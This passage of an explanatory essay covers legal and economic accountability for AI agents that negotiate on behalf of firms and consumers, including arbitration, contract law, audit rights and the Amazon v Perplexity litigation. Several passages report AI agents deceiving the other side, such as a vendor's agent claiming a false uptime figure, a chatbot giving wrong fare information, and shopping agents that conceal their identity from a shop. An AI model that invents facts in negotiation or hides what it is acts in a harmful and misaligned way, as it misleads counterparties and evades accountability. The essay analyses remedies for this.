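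### Records and judges

A neutral record of messages is fairly easy to create. Reid and colleagues propose that each firm sign the record of what its own agent did and add it to a shared log that reveals any later change. Payment networks and marketplaces already keep records of what passes through them, but elsewhere each firm usually keeps its own. Since a signature doesn't make an uptime log true, the contract should also name an outside monitoring service whose figures both sides accept.

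Courts, arbitrators and marketplace complaint desks can act as judges. Reid and colleagues recommend that the parties choose a judge and agree on what counts as evidence before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each principal can insist that its own agent behaved correctly.

The main weakness is the cost of a hearing. Suppose the vendor overcharged the clinic by $8,000, the clinic has a 60% chance of proving it, and a hearing would cost the clinic $5,000. The clinic can expect to recover only $4,800, so it won't bring the case, and a vendor that knows this risks little by overcharging. Card networks handle small purchases more cheaply by letting the buyer's bank reverse a payment, but a clinic that pays by bank transfer generally lacks this protection.

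Resolving disputes may become cheaper. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing, with a human arbitrator checking its decisions. The same process could suit a disagreement about what "downtime" means in a contract.

### Contracts, lies and penalties

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The clinic should therefore assume that a deal its agent signs will bind the clinic.

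The law is less clear when an agent goes beyond its instructions. When a human employee does this, the deal usually still binds an employer who gave the other side good reason to think the employee had authority. Courts have had few chances to decide how far this rule applies to software. In Quoine v B2C2, a fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court let the trades stand in 2020, after looking at what the programmer knew when writing the code. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its offers in advance.

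A firm probably can't escape responsibility for a false statement by blaming its agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The clinic could likewise argue that the vendor is responsible for its agent's 99.9% figure, but software contracts often exclude anything the seller said during the talks. To prove fraud, the clinic would normally have to show that someone at the vendor knew the figure was false or didn't care whether it was true, which is difficult if the agent invented it. The clinic's agent should therefore insist that the contract include the figure, so that the vendor is liable for missing it even if no one there knew it was false.

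Contract law is much worse at supplying penalties. In the earlier inspection example, deterring a lie worth $8,000 required a $40,000 penalty, but American courts usually refuse to enforce a term that sets damages far above the likely loss. If the vendor is caught one time in five and only has to return the $8,000, it gains $8,000 from each lie and repays $1,600 on average. Heavier penalties have to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator's fine or expulsion from a marketplace.

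AI developers can impose some penalties themselves. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company can warn users it suspects of breaking its rules, or slow or end their access. Losing access could hurt a vendor whose sales agent runs on Claude, but the vendor could switch to an open-weight model. Anthropic also sees only what passes through its own products, so it may be unable to tell that an uptime figure is false.

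### The right to look

Customers have no general right to inspect a supplier's systems, so most audit rights come from contracts, though a few laws require specific ones. In the EU, a company that handles personal data for a customer must let the customer, or an auditor the customer appoints, inspect how it does so. American health-privacy rules require the vendor to open its records on the use of patient data to the federal health department, but they give the clinic no equivalent right. Neither law covers pricing, and neither would normally get the clinic a full uptime log. Vendors often offer a report by an auditor they hired, which creates the same conflict of interest as the old pollution audits in Gujarat.

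A seller may also try to keep buyers' agents out altogether. The AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop from its user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it did not authorise this, and Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main federal law against hacking and a similar California law.

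On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping bots off Amazon. The judge found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The order never took effect because an appeals court put it on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

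The appeals court then overturned the order on August 4. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that this may leave users themselves exposed to legal claims.

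On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. It lost again on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It is still unsettled whether a shop can use its terms to ban its customers' agents.

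Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords.

Amazon reasonably argues that agents should identify themselves, because nobody can hold an agent to account if it hides what it is. But a shop that can recognise every agent can also quote agents different prices. An auditor that compares prices by posing as an ordinary customer would then learn little. A neutral registry could perhaps meet both needs by confirming that an agent has an accountable owner and disclosing the owner's name only if a judge asked for it. The shop could still turn away every registered agent, so a right of access would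 need separate legal protection.

### People whom neither agent represents

If the clinic accepts a discount to stay silent about an outage, the patients who couldn't book have little recourse. They usually can't sue over a contract they didn't sign, and a missed appointment is often too small a loss to justify suing.

Laws that the two parties can't override by contract protect outsiders better. If patients' records leak, American health-privacy rules generally require the clinic to tell the patients, and to tell the press if the leak affects more than 500 people in one state. These rules don't apply when a booking system merely stops working. In the EU, new rules on defective products will cover software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient injured by faulty software could claim compensation from its maker, but the rules don't help people who merely overpaid.

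Some harms have no single culprit. Reid and colleagues imagine many households whose agents all watch the same energy prices. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope, and the agents move on to the next seller, which does the same. A marketplace operator could slow this down by delaying each switch or pausing trade, but no single operator could do so on the open internet. Reid and colleagues add that an operator that did pause trade might lack legal cover for doing so. They base this on earlier trading algorithms, such as those that contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in American shares, rather than on the observed behaviour of language-model agents.

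Outsiders can sometimes argue their position in court. In the Perplexity case, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief against Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). But they could do this only because the dispute was public, so outsiders cannot file a brief when two agents settle privately.

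### When one side has the better agent

The clinic can at least afford a decent agent. A person buying a used car may have only a free one, and experiments have found that people with weaker agents pay more and may not notice. The gap is worse because a dealer can spread the cost of a better agent over many sales. A dealer that spends $100,000 on one and sells 50,000 cars pays $2 per sale, while a buyer who wanted the same quality would have to pay for it on a single purchase.

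One proposed remedy is a legal duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that online companies should owe the people whose data they hold duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. A similar duty for agents could stop a shopping agent from favouring sellers who pay its operator. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its shareholders profit from exploiting them. This objection is weaker when users pay for the agent themselves. However, a loyal agent can still negotiate poorly, and the duty would do less to prevent that than to prevent disloyalty.

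AI developers could also write rules for how their agents treat the other side. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from October that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how agents should represent people in negotiations over prices, customer-service disputes and salaries. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the question as how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

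Lawyers' rules would be a useful starting point. American lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but their rules don't ordinarily count a client's bottom line as such a fact. By that standard, the vendor's agent could bluff that it can't go below $26,000, but it could not claim 99.9% uptime if its logs showed otherwise. However, a lawyer who lies can lose the right to practise, and agents face no equivalent penalty. A developer's rules also cover only its own models, and the developer may be supplying both sides. A law firm in that position would need at least the consent of both clients.

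A consumer group could do more about weakness. If 50,000 members paid $2 each, they could match the dealer's $100,000 and share one strong negotiating agent. The group could also audit a dealer by sending it hundreds of test buyers with different stated budgets and publishing the quotes. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, already tests ordinary products in a similar way, buying them anonymously in shops. But dealers could refuse to deal with the group's agents, as Amazon has done with Muse, so this remedy may depend on how courts treat terms of service that ban such agents.

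Cooling-off periods are simpler, because they don't require anyone to have a better agent at the time of sale. EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days. Someone who bought with a free agent could pay for a stronger one to look for a better price in that time, and cancel if it found one. Businesses such as the clinic don't have this right unless they negotiate for it.

### Would rivals check more than neutral bodies?

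Neutral bodies would have to run many of these remedies, and they don't always do their work well. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008 and never investigated them competently. Several came from Harry Markopolos, whose employer, a competing firm, had asked him to design a product that matched Madoff's returns. He concluded that honest trading couldn't produce them. The SEC could have exposed the fraud by asking an outside clearing house whether Madoff had made the trades.

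Regulators can also depend too much on the firms they regulate. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. Courts are independent but slow. Amazon sued Perplexity more than a year ago, and shops still don't know whether they can ban AI agents.

Rivals may audit more often than a regulator does. Suppose a regulator inspects 2% of vendors a year and catches 90% of the false reports it examines, while each customer's agent audits 40% of the time and catches 50% of the false reports it examines. The regulator then has a 1.8% chance of catching a vendor that lies to one customer, and the customer has a 20% chance.

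But Markopolos had no power to demand Madoff's trading records, and he warned the SEC for eight years without success. Rivals also sometimes fail to look. Competing carmakers had the equipment to test Volkswagen's diesel cars, but a small team at West Virginia University, with money from a nonprofit, ran the road tests that led to the exposure of Volkswagen's cheating in 2015. Volkswagen admitted it only after regulators threatened not to approve its models for the next year.

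The danger of capture also depends on the trusted party's job. If a timestamping service favoured the vendor, the clinic could recompute a log's fingerprint and show that it didn't match. An arbitrator who decides whether a night-time outage counts as downtime is much harder to check, but publishing the rulings would help. If vendors won 70 of 100 such disputes before one arbitrator and 45 of 100 before the others, the clinics' agents would have good reason to find the pattern and object to that arbitrator.
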